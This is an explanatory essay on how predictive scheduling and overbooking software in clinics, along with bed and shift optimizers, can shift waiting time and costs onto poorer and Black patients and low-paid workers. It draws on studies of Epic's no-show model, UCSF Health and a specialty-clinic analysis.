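# How scheduling, bed and staffing software can shift costs onto disadvantaged patients and workers

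## What these systems optimize and who can end up paying

Clinics, hospitals and employers leave many routine decisions to software, such as which patient gets the 9:30 appointment, who moves into the next free ward bed, how many nurses work on Tuesday night and which shop assistant gets the Saturday shift. An *operational optimizer* is software that chooses schedules, beds or shifts to score best on a stated efficiency measure. The measure is usually something a manager can count, such as idle staff time, overtime, empty beds or wages.

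Software can do well on such a measure and still leave some people worse off, for example patients who wait longer or employees whose hours change from week to week. A *burden shift* is a change in who bears the costs of a service, rather than in their total, and it can happen without anyone intending it. If the people with longer waits and unstable hours are mainly poor, publicly insured, low-paid or from a minority, part of the organization's efficiency gain comes out of their time and income.

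### Prediction, then optimization

Most of these systems work in two stages. A statistical model first estimates things like whether a patient will attend an appointment, how many days an inpatient will stay, or how many customers will come in on Saturday afternoon. A second program then uses those estimates to pick the plan with the lowest cost. Researchers call this "predict-then-optimize", and *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists healthcare operations among its uses, alongside routing, pricing and inventory control.

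Medical appointments are one example. A *no-show* is an appointment the patient misses without cancelling in time; the English NHS says "did not attend". Many clinics respond by overbooking. *Predictive overbooking* gives two patients the same slot and uses predicted chances of attending to choose both the slot and the patients.

*Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (Peng, 2023) describes a tool that a small company, Streamline Data Science, built for the St. Thomas Community Health Center in New Orleans. St. Thomas is a *safety-net provider*, a clinic or hospital that treats mainly uninsured, publicly insured or poor patients, and its patients missed about a quarter of their appointments. The model estimates the probability that each booked patient won't come, and the tool adds up these probabilities for each doctor and hour. Four quarter-hour appointments with a 25%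 no-show risk each add up to one expected absence, so the doctor might book a fifth patient into that hour. A dashboard colours the hours yellow, orange or red, and staff decide where to overbook. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that leave less to the staff, because a second stage after the prediction assigns every patient to a slot.

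Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts no-shows. If 20% of patients miss their appointments, a model that predicts everyone will come is 80% accurate but useless. Streamline instead tuned its model to the *AUC*, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a no-show) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equal to guessing. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will miss their appointments. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, which matters for a tool that adds the probabilities together.

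A better prediction does not guarantee a better plan. In Liu's example, a driver chooses between a road with a known cost of 1 and a road whose cost depends on weather and traffic, which Liu scores from 0 to 8. The driver only needs to know whether the second road costs more or less than 1. In Liu's data, the line with the better overall fit puts the switching point at a score of 4 instead of near 1, so it sends drivers down the wrong road at every score in between. A line with a worse overall fit gets the switching point right. Prediction errors do harm when they change which option the plan chooses, and an overall accuracy score does not show which people are near that switching point.

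### Objective functions and weights

An optimizer needs a single number by which to compare plans. The *objective function* is the formula that it tries to make as small or as large as possible. In appointment scheduling the usual one is the *schedule cost*, a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime:

schedule cost = a × (patients' total waiting) + b × (provider's idle time) + c × (provider's overtime)

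The weights a, b and c work as exchange rates. If b is ten times a, the optimizer will add up to ten minutes of patient waiting to save the doctor one idle minute. Someone has to choose these rates, because the mathematics does not determine them. Chen and Hooker (2020) argue in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that adding a fairness term does not remove this difficulty. A modeller can give total benefit a weight of 1 − λ and some measure of fairness a weight of λ, but it is hard to say what a particular λ means in practice, especially when the two are measured in different units.

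So the weights settle the trade between patients and doctor. As between one patient and another, the formula contains only a total. Chen and Hooker mention crisis managers who, after a disaster, send repair crews to the cities first because that restores power to more households quickly, while rural areas stay dark for a very long time. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a town and the countryside around it have 1,000 households each, and that there are three possible repair plans:

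| Plan | Town: hours without power | Countryside: hours without power | Total household-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 12,000 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12,000 |
| C | 1 | 10.5 | 11,500 |

An optimizer that minimizes the total ranks A and B equally and picks C over both. Moving from A to B only shifts the burden. Moving from A to C cuts the total by 4% but lengthens the countryside's outage by 75%. A manager who sees only the last column sees an improvement. The total would also be the same if town and countryside swapped places, because a sum doesn't depend on which group contributed which amount.

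Designers use a sum partly because it is easy to write down. In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (2021), Chen and Hooker observe that efficiency or cost is normally easy to put into a formula, whereas fairness has several meanings and no generally accepted formula for any of them. One family of alternatives is based on the outcome for whoever does worst. For example, an objective that minimized the longest outage would pick plan A. Shanklin and colleagues describe two versions for appointments. A *race-aware objective* minimizes the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest. A *race-unaware objective* does not use race and protects the individuals expected to wait longest.

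### Three sources of unequal burden

An optimizer can shift burdens onto a disadvantaged group because its predictions are wrong, because its predictions are right and reflect an existing disadvantage, or because its objective leaves some burdens out. A single system may well have all three problems, but each needs a different fix.

Wrong predictions have received a lot of attention in medicine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a 2024 study, reports that widely used algorithms that took past health spending as a sign of future need underestimated the needs of Black patients. It also cites models of intensive-care deaths and asthma attacks that performed worse for poorer groups. Cancer screening is an example in *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020). Doctors in affluent communities look harder for thyroid and breast cancer, which inflates the rates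 of diagnosis there, so a model that learns from diagnoses could steer still more screening towards people who already get plenty.

Who loses from a wrong prediction depends on what the software optimizes. Wang and Chen (2026) make this point about an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, and an example with two people illustrates it. Suppose each would gain 10 points of benefit from an hour of a nurse's time, but the model predicts only 5 for the second person. An optimizer that maximizes total predicted benefit gives the whole hour to the first person. One that equalizes predicted benefit gives the first person 20 minutes and the second 40, so the same error now hurts the first person, who would have received 30 minutes if the prediction had been correct.

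A fairness rule may not catch the problem, because only predictions are available when the decision is made. Osei (2026), in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines*, trained a model to predict incomes from US census data and used an optimizer to divide a budget so that two groups received equal predicted benefit per person. The rule held for the predictions, but about a third of the original disparity remained when measured on actual incomes (34% in California, 36% in Texas), and nobody could have detected it from the predictions alone. The study used existing data and treated income as a stand-in for benefit, so the exact fraction may not apply to beds or shifts.

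Accurate predictions can also lead to longer waits for Black patients. People miss appointments because they cannot leave work or have no transport, and these obstacles are more common among the poor. Shanklin and colleagues note that low-income patients in the United States miss more appointments and that Black patients are disproportionately low-income. A model that predicts attendance accurately will therefore give Black patients, on average, a lower chance of attending. The optimizer then puts the patients least likely to attend into double-booked slots or the slots just after them, where waits are longest.

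Some of those patients would have turned up on time. Paulus and Kent give an example of two groups in which 20% and 30% of people have the outcome that a model predicts, such as a no-show. For a "high risk" flag to mean the same thing in both groups, the model must wrongly flag 20% of the reliable people in the first group and about 39% of those in the second. Treating the score consistently therefore makes a reliable patient from the group with more no-shows about twice as likely to be flagged as one from the other group.

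Even if a model gave every patient's true probability of attending, the pattern would remain. If it could foresee each absence with certainty, the clinic would double-book only the slots that were going to be empty, and nobody would wait because of double-booking, but no model does this. When the good itself is scarce, even certainty would not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a bank that maximizes profit by lending to the customers least likely to default. Perfect foresight would only make the bank better at turning away people whose poverty makes default more likely. The same problem appears in one of Osei's simulations, where there is enough money for 30% of the population and the smaller group has lower true outcomes on average. With perfect predictions and no fairness rule, Osei's settings imply that the money reaches about 40% of the larger group and 7%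 of the smaller.

Paulus and Kent suggest worrying about a prediction when it is "polar", meaning that one end of the score always leads to something worse for the person being scored. An accurate diagnosis usually helps both doctor and patient, but an accurate no-show score helps the clinic, and if the clinic uses it for overbooking, a patient is always better off with a low score. The polarity reverses if the clinic uses the same score to decide whom to phone with a reminder, because patients with high scores then get help.

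The remaining source of harm is whatever the software's objective omits. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) borrows the economists' term "negative externalities" for harms that a system causes to its users, other people or the environment. Its example is traffic apps, which show each driver the quickest route but can worsen congestion for all drivers when heavily used. A hospital equivalent is *boarding*, when patients wait in the emergency department for a ward bed after the decision to admit them. Software that scores a bed plan on ward occupancy alone ignores that wait. Similarly, a shop's scheduling program that minimizes wages ignores the childcare an employee has to rearrange when a shift moves.

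Even perfect predictions don't account for costs left out of what the software optimizes. A shop that knew exactly how many customers to expect would still be minimizing wages. Spreading the burden evenly may not help much either. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a system that distributes bad working conditions fairly leaves every worker badly off.

The published results of the St. Thomas pilot cover overbookings and the use of doctors' time but not how long patients waited, so any increase in waiting would not show up. Before the pilot began in May 2022, the clinic overbooked one or two appointments a day, and its doctors were busy for 67% to 73% of their available time. By October it was overbooking more than ten a day, and the doctors were busy for 72% to 76%. Peng warns that these figures were already rising before the pilot, so the tool may not account for all of the increase.

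### How common the systems are in US hospitals

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic health records, up from 66% the year before. Among those hospitals, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67% in a year, and only its use for billing grew faster.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the next round, which ran from April to October 2025. Of the 2,351 hospitals that responded, 2,203 had answered the questions on AI adoption and had complete background data, and 69% of these used predictive AI. This is probably not a decline from 2024, because the 2024 figure left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 figure counts them as non-users. The 2025 figure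 also includes tools outside the health record; without them, it would be 57%. For scheduling, 53% of all hospitals reported using AI in 2025. The 2024 figures work out to roughly 48% of all hospitals, so use may still be growing, but the change of method makes that hard to confirm.

Adoption has no simple relationship to poverty. Richwine and colleagues found that, other things being equal, hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, while hospitals with the heaviest load of unpaid care were 4 points more likely. Belonging to a multi-hospital system was associated with a much larger difference, 24 points. The questionnaire lists "predicting no-shows" as an example of scheduling use, but has no question about whether hospitals then double-book the patients they expect to miss appointments or call them with a reminder.

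## How overbooking makes likely no-shows wait longer

An optimizer that minimizes the schedule cost gives the longest waits to the patients least likely to attend, even if its formula includes neither race nor income. It books these patients into shared slots because they are less likely to both turn up, but when they do, one has to wait.

### Where the cheapest schedule puts unreliable patients

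The schedule cost is a × waiting + b × idle time + c × overtime. Nobody knows in advance who will come, so the software uses expected values, which are averages over every possible combination of patients present and absent. Researchers have used versions of this objective for years. *Asymptotically optimal appointment schedules with customer no-shows* (2017) uses a weighted sum of the customers' expected waiting and the expected time the server needs after closing to clear the backlog. Stauffer (2025) weighs waiting, idle time and overtime in clinics where some patients see only a physician assistant and others also see a physician.

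Double-booking makes someone wait only if both patients come. If they attend independently, with probabilities p and q, the chance of that is p × q. Two patients who each attend 90% of the time will both come in 81% of cases, compared with 36% for two who each attend 60% of the time. Double-booking therefore causes the least waiting, on average, when the two patients least likely to attend share a slot.

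After the double-booked slot itself, the next best place for a likely no-show is the slot directly after it. If both double-booked patients come, the doctor falls one appointment behind, and everyone who turns up later has to wait until someone's absence lets the doctor catch up. Putting a likely no-show next gives the doctor the best chance of catching up right away. Shanklin and colleagues credit the general result to a 2014 paper by Zacharias and Pinedo. The schedule keeps expected delays low because these patients often stay away, but those who do come wait longer.

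### A worked example

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the effect with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. Their illustration has no probabilities, so suppose that patients A and B each attend with probability 0.9, and C, D and E each with probability 0.6. Suppose also that everyone who comes is on time and every appointment lasts 30 minutes. The software books A at 9:00, B at 9:30, D and E together at 10:00, and C at 10:30.

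A and B never wait. If D comes, there is a 60% chance that E comes too, and then one of the two, picked at random, waits 30 minutes. D and E therefore each wait an average of 0.6 × ½ × 30 = 9 minutes when they come. C waits 30 minutes if both D and E have come. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so C waits an average of 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 minutes.

On average, 3.6 of the five patients attend and need 108 minutes of the doctor's time, while the session lasts 120 minutes. Whatever the order, the doctor is therefore idle for an average of 12 minutes, plus one minute for every minute of overtime. Each minute of overtime thus adds b + c to the cost, so which order has the lowest cost depends only on how large b + c is compared with a. The last column of the table assumes that b + c is four times a and leaves out the 12 idle minutes common to every order.

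| Order of the slots | Total waiting (expected minutes) | Overtime (expected minutes) | Cost if overtime counts 4 times as much as waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D+E | 10.8 | 10.8 | 54.0 |
| A, B, D+E, C | 17.3 | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| A, D+E, C, B | 23.1 | 5.8 | 46.4 |
| D+E, C, A, B | 28.4 | 5.2 | 49.4 |
| C, D, A+B, E | 38.9 | 14.6 | 97.2 |

The second row is the schedule described above. It has the lowest weighted total of waiting, overtime and idle time when a minute of overtime, with the idle minute it brings, counts between 1.5 and 9 times as much as a minute of waiting. Below 1.5, the total is lower with the shared slot at the end of the session, and above 9, it is lower with the slot at the start. The best position for the shared slot depends on the weights, but two of the patients with a 0.6 chance of attending always share it. If the two reliable patients share it instead, as in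 the bottom row, waiting and overtime are each 2.25 times as high as in the second row.

Shanklin and colleagues' illustration resembles the third row. In their illustration, C, D and E are Black and A and B are not. B waits only if C, D and E all turn up, which is unlikely.

To separate the effect of prediction from that of double-booking, suppose the clinic kept the shared slot at 10:00 but assigned the five places at random. Expected waiting would then total 26.2 minutes and expected overtime 10.9. A and B would wait 6.8 minutes on average when they came, and C, D and E 7.8 minutes. Under the optimized schedule, A and B wait nothing, while the other three average 9.6 minutes. Prediction therefore cuts total waiting by a third and overtime by 40%. A and B gain more than the total saving in waiting time, because the three least reliable patients wait almost two minutes longer on average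 than under random assignment.

The example exaggerates the contrast between the groups. Real appointments overrun, so everybody waits a little, and many patients in the group that misses more appointments are reliable. A real day also has too many possible patient orders to list. *Asymptotically optimal appointment schedules with customer no-shows* classifies the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Schedulers generally use rules of thumb that find a good order instead of the best one.

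### The specialty-clinic study

In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (posted in 2019 and published in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* in 2021), Samorani, Harris and colleagues used a large specialty clinic's records to estimate how large the effect might be with real patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at an outpatient clinic on the US East Coast, according to Jercich's *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023).

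Black patients at the clinic had a higher no-show probability than other patients. Studies of other specialties have found wide gaps. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* cites a study of 25,381 appointments at an orthopaedic clinic in 2016, where the odds of a no-show were 1.96 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. At that ratio, if 10% of white patients missed their appointments, about 18% of Black patients would. In an eye practice with more than 106,000 visits, the odds were 1.75 times as high for Black patients.

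Samorani and colleagues computed the schedules that predictive overbooking would produce for these patients. Black patients would wait about 30% longer on average than non-Black patients. One of the other objective functions the team tried removed the gap with very little loss of efficiency.

The study computed schedules from a clinic's real appointments, but nobody ran the clinic on those schedules and timed patients' waits. It supports the claim that the standard method, given this clinic's patients, would produce a racial gap in waiting times of about 30%. A clinic with a smaller difference in no-show rates, or one that overbooked less, would presumably see a smaller gap. Some accounts present the computed waits as if patients had experienced them. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes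 Black patients waiting 30% longer at doctors' offices, and Healthcare Brew reports that an algorithm in use at the clinic "forced" them to wait.

The gap may be unfair even if the predictions are accurate. Jercich quotes the study's argument that the obstacles keeping Black patients away have their roots in racial discrimination, so a worse slot would penalize them for conditions they have already suffered from. On the other side, one could argue that people who are likely to miss appointments burden the clinic and may fairly get the worse slots. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that the no-show probability is "a little bit like a credit score", and lenders do charge risky borrowers more. But lenders and employers in the United States face rules on the use of protected characteristics such as race, whereas Samorani describes healthcare as "quite unregulated" in this respect.

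The example shows a further weakness in the argument from cost. A patient who misses an appointment doesn't wait at the clinic, so D waits only on days when D shows up as the clinic asked.

### Waiting times in real clinics

*Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (Parente, Salvatore and colleagues, 2018) describes the closest thing to a field test, a predictive overbooking system used from January 2015 in the MRI ward of a large diagnostic centre in southern Italy. Two days ahead, the program took a cautious estimate of each patient's no-show probability, multiplied it by the length of the examination and added up the results. Once the expected gaps were long enough for another scan, it created an extra slot next to the booking with the highest no-show probability, so that patient was the first who might have to share scanner time. The centre gave the extra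 slot to the next person who asked for one.

Parente and colleagues compared 112 days with overbooking to 62 days without it. With overbooking, revenue per hour was 15.4% higher. Patients waited 6.2 minutes longer and staff worked 10 more minutes of overtime, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that overbooking did not harm the quality of care.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The t-statistic for waiting time is 0.34, which implies a standard error of about 18 minutes, so the true effect could range from a fall of half an hour to a rise of about 40 minutes. The comparison also averages across all patients, so even if the average wait rose only slightly, it could have risen much more for patients booked next to the extra slots.

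In their simulation, with a 15% no-show rate and a single scanner, overbooking added 3.6 minutes to the average wait and 12.6% to hourly revenue. In a second set of runs, the added wait shrank from 6.7 minutes with one scanner to 2.7 with five, because a delayed patient could take whichever scanner came free first. Patients can't switch like this when a doctor works alone or when a clinic requires them to see their own doctor.

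*Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* (Taheri-Shirazi, Namdar and colleagues, 2023) examines both missed visits and long waits, using data on about 74,000 imaging appointments at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto between June 2018 and March 2021. Families missed 3.6% of the appointments, and among families who were not late, 19% waited more than an hour. The researchers had no information on each household's income or language, so they used census figures for its postal code. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely.

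| Characteristic | Odds ratio for a missed appointment | Odds ratio for a wait of over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income in the area | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| More non-English speakers in the area | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| More single caregivers in the area | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Greater distance from the hospital | 0.88 | 1.18 |

If overbooking caused the long waits, groups that miss more appointments should also wait longer. Families from poorer areas did miss more appointments and more often waited over an hour. But families from areas with more non-English speakers or more single caregivers also missed more appointments, and they were *less* likely to have a long wait. Families who lived far away kept their appointments more often and still waited longer. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues did not test whether double-booking caused any of these waits, and they describe the reports of algorithms double-booking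 disadvantaged patients as anecdotal.

Much larger data sets exist for the United States, but they don't separate clinics that overbook from those that don't. In *Outpatient Office Wait Times And Quality Of Care For Medicaid Patients*, Oostrom, Einav and Finkelstein measured how long patients sat in the waiting room past their appointment time in 21 million visits. Lagasse's news report on the study gives a median wait of 4.6 minutes for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 4.1 minutes for the privately insured. Patients waited more than 20 minutes in 18% of Medicaid visits and 16.3% of privately insured visits, according to the same report.

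These gaps are much smaller than 30%, and they exist partly because the two groups go to different practices. Among patients of the same physician, those on Medicaid waited only 5% longer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the study. The 5% figure is more relevant here because double-booking affects which of a doctor's patients wait on a given day. It is consistent with scheduling having a modest average effect across thousands of practices, most of which may never have used no-show predictions. A particular clinic could still have a much larger gap.

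Surveys that ask people how they spent their day show wider differences. *Disparities in Time Spent Seeking Medical Care in the United States* (Ray, Chari and colleagues, 2015) examines the total time that a visit takes, using the American Time Use Survey for 2005 to 2013. Patients spent an average of 86 minutes at the clinic, and Black patients 99, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Unemployed, minority patients face longer wait, travel times for care*. White patients averaged 80 minutes and Hispanic patients 105, Madison365 reports. Time face to face with doctors did not differ, and Ray suspects that waiting, paperwork and paying bills account for much of the gap.

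In an earlier study with the same kind of data, *How much time do Americans spend seeking health care?*, Carr, Ibuka and Russell (2010) found that Hispanic patients and those of other ethnicities waited significantly longer than white patients. Black patients spent significantly longer travelling, but their waits did not differ significantly from those of white patients. They suggest that overcrowded clinics in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods explain the differences. So minority patients in the United States spent longer on a medical visit for reasons that need not involve scheduling software. Predictive overbooking would add to this existing disparity, but no published measurement isolates how much.

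### What overbooking does for other patients

The strongest reason to overbook is that another patient needs the appointment. Peng points out that when a patient doesn't show up, that patient misses out on care, and another may have been turned away because the day looked full. Overbooking can get the second patient seen, though it doesn't help the first. In the years before the Italian MRI ward began overbooking, patients typically waited about a week between booking and examination. The extra slots opened two days ahead, so patients who took one could be examined several days sooner.

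Clinics also have a financial reason to overbook. *Health care overbooking cost minimization model* cites an estimate that no-shows cost US hospitals between 3% and 14% of potential revenue, and a safety-net provider with thin margins may need that money to stay open. The benefit grows with the no-show rate: in Parente and colleagues' simulation, overbooking raised hourly revenue by 2.9% when 5% of patients missed their appointments and by 26.2% when 30% did, while the added wait rose only from 1.2 to 4.9 minutes.

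One alternative to overbooking is open access, in which a clinic keeps slots free for people who call at short notice. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison in which modest overbooking met demand and filled slots better than open access, but with some added overtime and waiting. How long patients wait depends a good deal on how much a clinic overbooks. Booking five patients into four slots makes a few people wait half an hour now and then, but a clinic that keeps adding patients will eventually run late every day.

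Having some patients wait a few more minutes so that others can be seen days earlier seems fair if the same kinds of people do the waiting and get the earlier appointments. That is roughly the case at a community clinic where nearly all patients are poor. The trade is less clearly fair at a specialty clinic with a mixed population, because Black patients do a disproportionate share of the waiting while the extra appointments go to anyone who asks for one.

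### Whether long waits lead to more missed visits

Critics of predictive overbooking also claim that it reinforces itself. Samorani, in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an early summary of the specialty-clinic study, suggests that a bad experience in the waiting room may make patients less engaged and lead to more no-shows. The Black Women's Health Imperative, whose president Linda Goler Blount co-authored the study, adds that more no-shows lead to still more overbooking (BWHI, 2019).

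In this loop, lower attendance lengthens waits only if the clinic responds by booking more people. Suppose that long waits discouraged C, D and E in the example, so that their chance of attending fell from 0.6 to 0.5. If the clinic kept the same schedule, more patients would miss care, but those who came would wait less because patients would collide less often in the shared slot. The average wait would fall from 9 minutes to 7.5 for D and E, and from 10.8 to 7.5 for C. The clinic would still have a reason to book more people, since the expected number of patients for its four slots would have dropped from 3.6 to 3.3.

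There is only indirect evidence for the first link in the loop, that long waits lead to missed visits. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) followed 28,090 patients of a Texas network of community clinics over two consecutive appointments. Patients whose first appointment was scheduled for about 15 minutes longer had 10% lower odds of missing the second. This suggests that what happens at one visit may influence whether people come back. But the study measured scheduled appointment length, not time in the waiting room, and people booked for longer visits may have had health problems that gave them more reason to return.

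The association between waiting and missing the next appointment was also small compared with those for insurance and race. Patients on Medicaid had 66% higher odds of missing that appointment than privately insured patients, and uninsured patients had 47% higher odds. Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients. Even if waiting does discourage people from returning, it probably explains only a small part of why these groups miss more visits. Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues also mention a web survey of 5,000 patients, who cared more about time with the doctor than time in the waiting room.

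No-shows have a better-documented link to the number of days patients wait for an appointment than to the time they spend in the waiting room. In the Italian MRI ward, each extra day between booking and examination raised the odds of a no-show by about 2.4%, which compounds to a doubling over 30 days. If overbooking shortens the wait for an appointment, it could therefore reduce no-shows, but it could also increase them by making patients wait longer in the waiting room, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

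Longer waits could also explain part of the racial gap in attendance. For *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*, Wisniewski and Walker (2020) had test callers ask for appointments at 804 US doctors' offices. The offices gave Black and Hispanic callers later dates than white callers with the same insurance. If later dates lead to more missed visits in the United States, as they did in Italy, then some of what a model learns about Black patients' attendance would result from offices giving them later dates.

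A simpler loop can occur without any change in behaviour. No-show models rely heavily on a patient's attendance record. In Parente and colleagues' model, a patient who had missed half of earlier bookings had about twice the odds of missing the next one as a patient who had missed none, other things being equal. Someone who misses a few visits because of an unreliable bus will therefore get a higher predicted risk and, in a clinic that overbooks by prediction, worse slots. If the bus service improves and the patient starts to come every time, the predicted risk falls only gradually as kept appointments accumulate, so the patient ends up in slots meant for likely no-shows in the meantime.

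## No-show software as sold and used in the United States and England

Many clinics can get no-show predictions without building a model, because the company that supplies their health records software also supplies one. Epic Systems is a major supplier of this software in the United States. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* that more than 142 healthcare organizations use Epic's no-show model. The software shows a predicted risk beside each appointment, and the clinic decides how to use it. Ardent, the health system described in MGMA's *Mirror mirror on the wall will the patient show at all*, has used the predictions to choose which patients to phone for confirmation. A clinic could also use them to choose which patients to double-book.

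### What UCSF Health found in Epic's model

UCSF Health, the health system of the University of California San Francisco, considered using Epic's model for overbooking. It was losing about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year, according to *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021). Before switching the model on, Sara Murray, a doctor who helps run UCSF's information systems, and her colleagues checked its inputs. They found the patient's ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class (roughly, who pays the bills), alongside details such as the time and day of the appointment. They described the case in a post for the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2020.

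The team worried that overbooking based on these inputs would take resources away from people who were already marginalized. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* gives their example of a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around, makes it to the clinic on time and finds the appointment double-booked. Murray also pointed out that, besides making patients wait, double-booking may worsen their care, because when both patients come, one rushed doctor has to see them in a short slot meant for one.

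UCSF then built its own version using only the patient's history of no-shows and features of the appointment, such as the time, the day of the week and how far ahead the patient had booked. Murray said it performed "basically identical to Epic". Ethnicity, religion and the other features UCSF left out had apparently added nothing that the remaining inputs didn't already provide.

Even so, UCSF refused to use the new model for overbooking. It used the score only for what the team called "patient-positive" measures, such as reminders, phone calls or a paid ride to the clinic. In the 12 clinics that tried this, no-shows fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the programme caused.

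If the 9% fall held across the whole health system and all the lost slots came from no-shows, UCSF would recover about 22,500 of its 250,000 lost slots. The refusal therefore leaves some slots empty that other patients could have used. Murray and her colleagues accept demographic inputs in some models, because they can be important predictors of health and access to care. They object to letting a score that reflects demographic disadvantage, even indirectly, trigger an action that makes an individual patient worse off.

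### How past no-shows replace the removed inputs

A patient's attendance record partly reflects the obstacles the patient has faced. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have no reliable transport and miss 30% of their appointments, while the other half have a car and miss 10%. Each patient has ten past appointments on file, and the model flags anyone who missed three or more. It has no data on transport, income or race. If each absence is independent of the others, the model will flag 62% of the patients without reliable transport and 7% of those with a car, so about nine in ten flagged patients will lack reliable transport. If Black patients are overrepresented among those without reliable transport, they will also be overrepresented among the flagged patients.

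A *proxy* is an input that carries information about another input. Removing race from a model doesn't remove the proxies for race, and a model that predicts well will usually use them. The better a patient's attendance record predicts future absences, the more fully it can serve as a proxy for whatever caused the earlier ones.

Removing the sensitive inputs still helps some patients. A model that uses ethnicity can give different scores to two patients with identical, spotless records, which UCSF's version cannot do. In the example, 38% of the patients without transport missed two or fewer of their ten appointments, so they are not flagged, though a model that used transport directly might have flagged them. However, the average gap between the groups remains, and it determines which group waits more.

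It is reasonable to treat attendance history differently from religion or ethnicity when patients had a choice about attending, because it records what they did. That reason is much weaker for a patient whose employer wouldn't give them the morning off, and the record doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### What Epic changed

Epic later replaced the model with version 2, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Mason's *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV* lists its 22 inputs, which do not include ethnicity, religion, financial class or body mass index. According to Mason, Epic removed race and sex because of concerns about harm to marginalized groups.

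Epic's revision still uses the patient's past no-show rate, so it has the same limit as UCSF's. Version 2 also uses the number of past emergency visits and hospital stays, which depend on health and access to care, and an "appointment zip code". American neighbourhoods differ greatly by income and race, so the zip code could be another proxy, at least if it is the patient's own and not the clinic's.

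Mason tested version 2 of Epic's no-show model on 1,406 appointments of 674 people with HIV at the University of Chicago in early 2022. The AUC was 0.65, below the 0.71 to 0.81 that Epic reports. One reason may be that the training data came from two unnamed healthcare organizations between February and October 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted attendance.

For HIV appointments alone, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. Mason's team built a model that reached 0.78 using seven of Epic's inputs along with race, sex and two laboratory results. Mason concludes that demographic information may improve predictions for such patients, which would mean that Epic lost some accuracy by removing it. But the new model also had the advantages of the laboratory results and of training on the clinic's own patients. Mason names sex, but not race, among the important inputs, so the comparison is weak evidence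 that leaving out race greatly reduces accuracy.

### How well the score predicts in Texas

The largest independent test produced a worse result for Epic. Agovi and colleagues tested version 1 at 12 community clinics of JPS Health Network, a safety-net provider in north Texas. They took one appointment for each of 92,457 adults between May 2022 and April 2023, and patients missed 23% of them. The AUC was 0.58, only a little better than guessing.

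| Group | AUC | No-shows predicted for every 100 that occurred | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.58 | 99 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 101 | 0.41 |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 0.58 | 86 | 0.41 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 0.60 | 105 | 0.52 |
| Other or unrecorded, non-Hispanic | 0.53 | 127 | 0.18 |

The model predicted almost exactly the right total number of no-shows but spread the risk badly among patients. The *calibration slope*, which measures this spread, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. This model's slope was 0.41. If the model were right about patients whose predicted risk equals the 23% average, patients with a predicted risk of 50% would miss about 33% of their appointments, and patients with a predicted risk of 5% would miss about 13%.

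Double-booking based on such a score would often go wrong. If two patients each have a predicted 50% risk of not showing up, the predicted chance that both come is 25%. If their true risk is 33%, that chance is 45%, so one of them has to wait nearly twice as often as planned. A tool that adds up probabilities, like the one at St. Thomas, would get the total about right for a typical mix of patients, but it would overestimate absences in any hour filled with high-risk patients.

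The low AUC also means that the patients a clinic double-books are only slightly less reliable than the rest. If the scores of attenders and non-attenders follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.58 implies that about 30% of the riskiest fifth of patients would miss their appointments, compared with 21% of the others. If two of these high-risk patients shared a slot, both would arrive about 49% of the time, compared with 59% for two patients picked at random. Double-booking by score instead of at random therefore prevents roughly one in six of the cases where both patients arrive, but it repeatedly gives the same people the bad slots.

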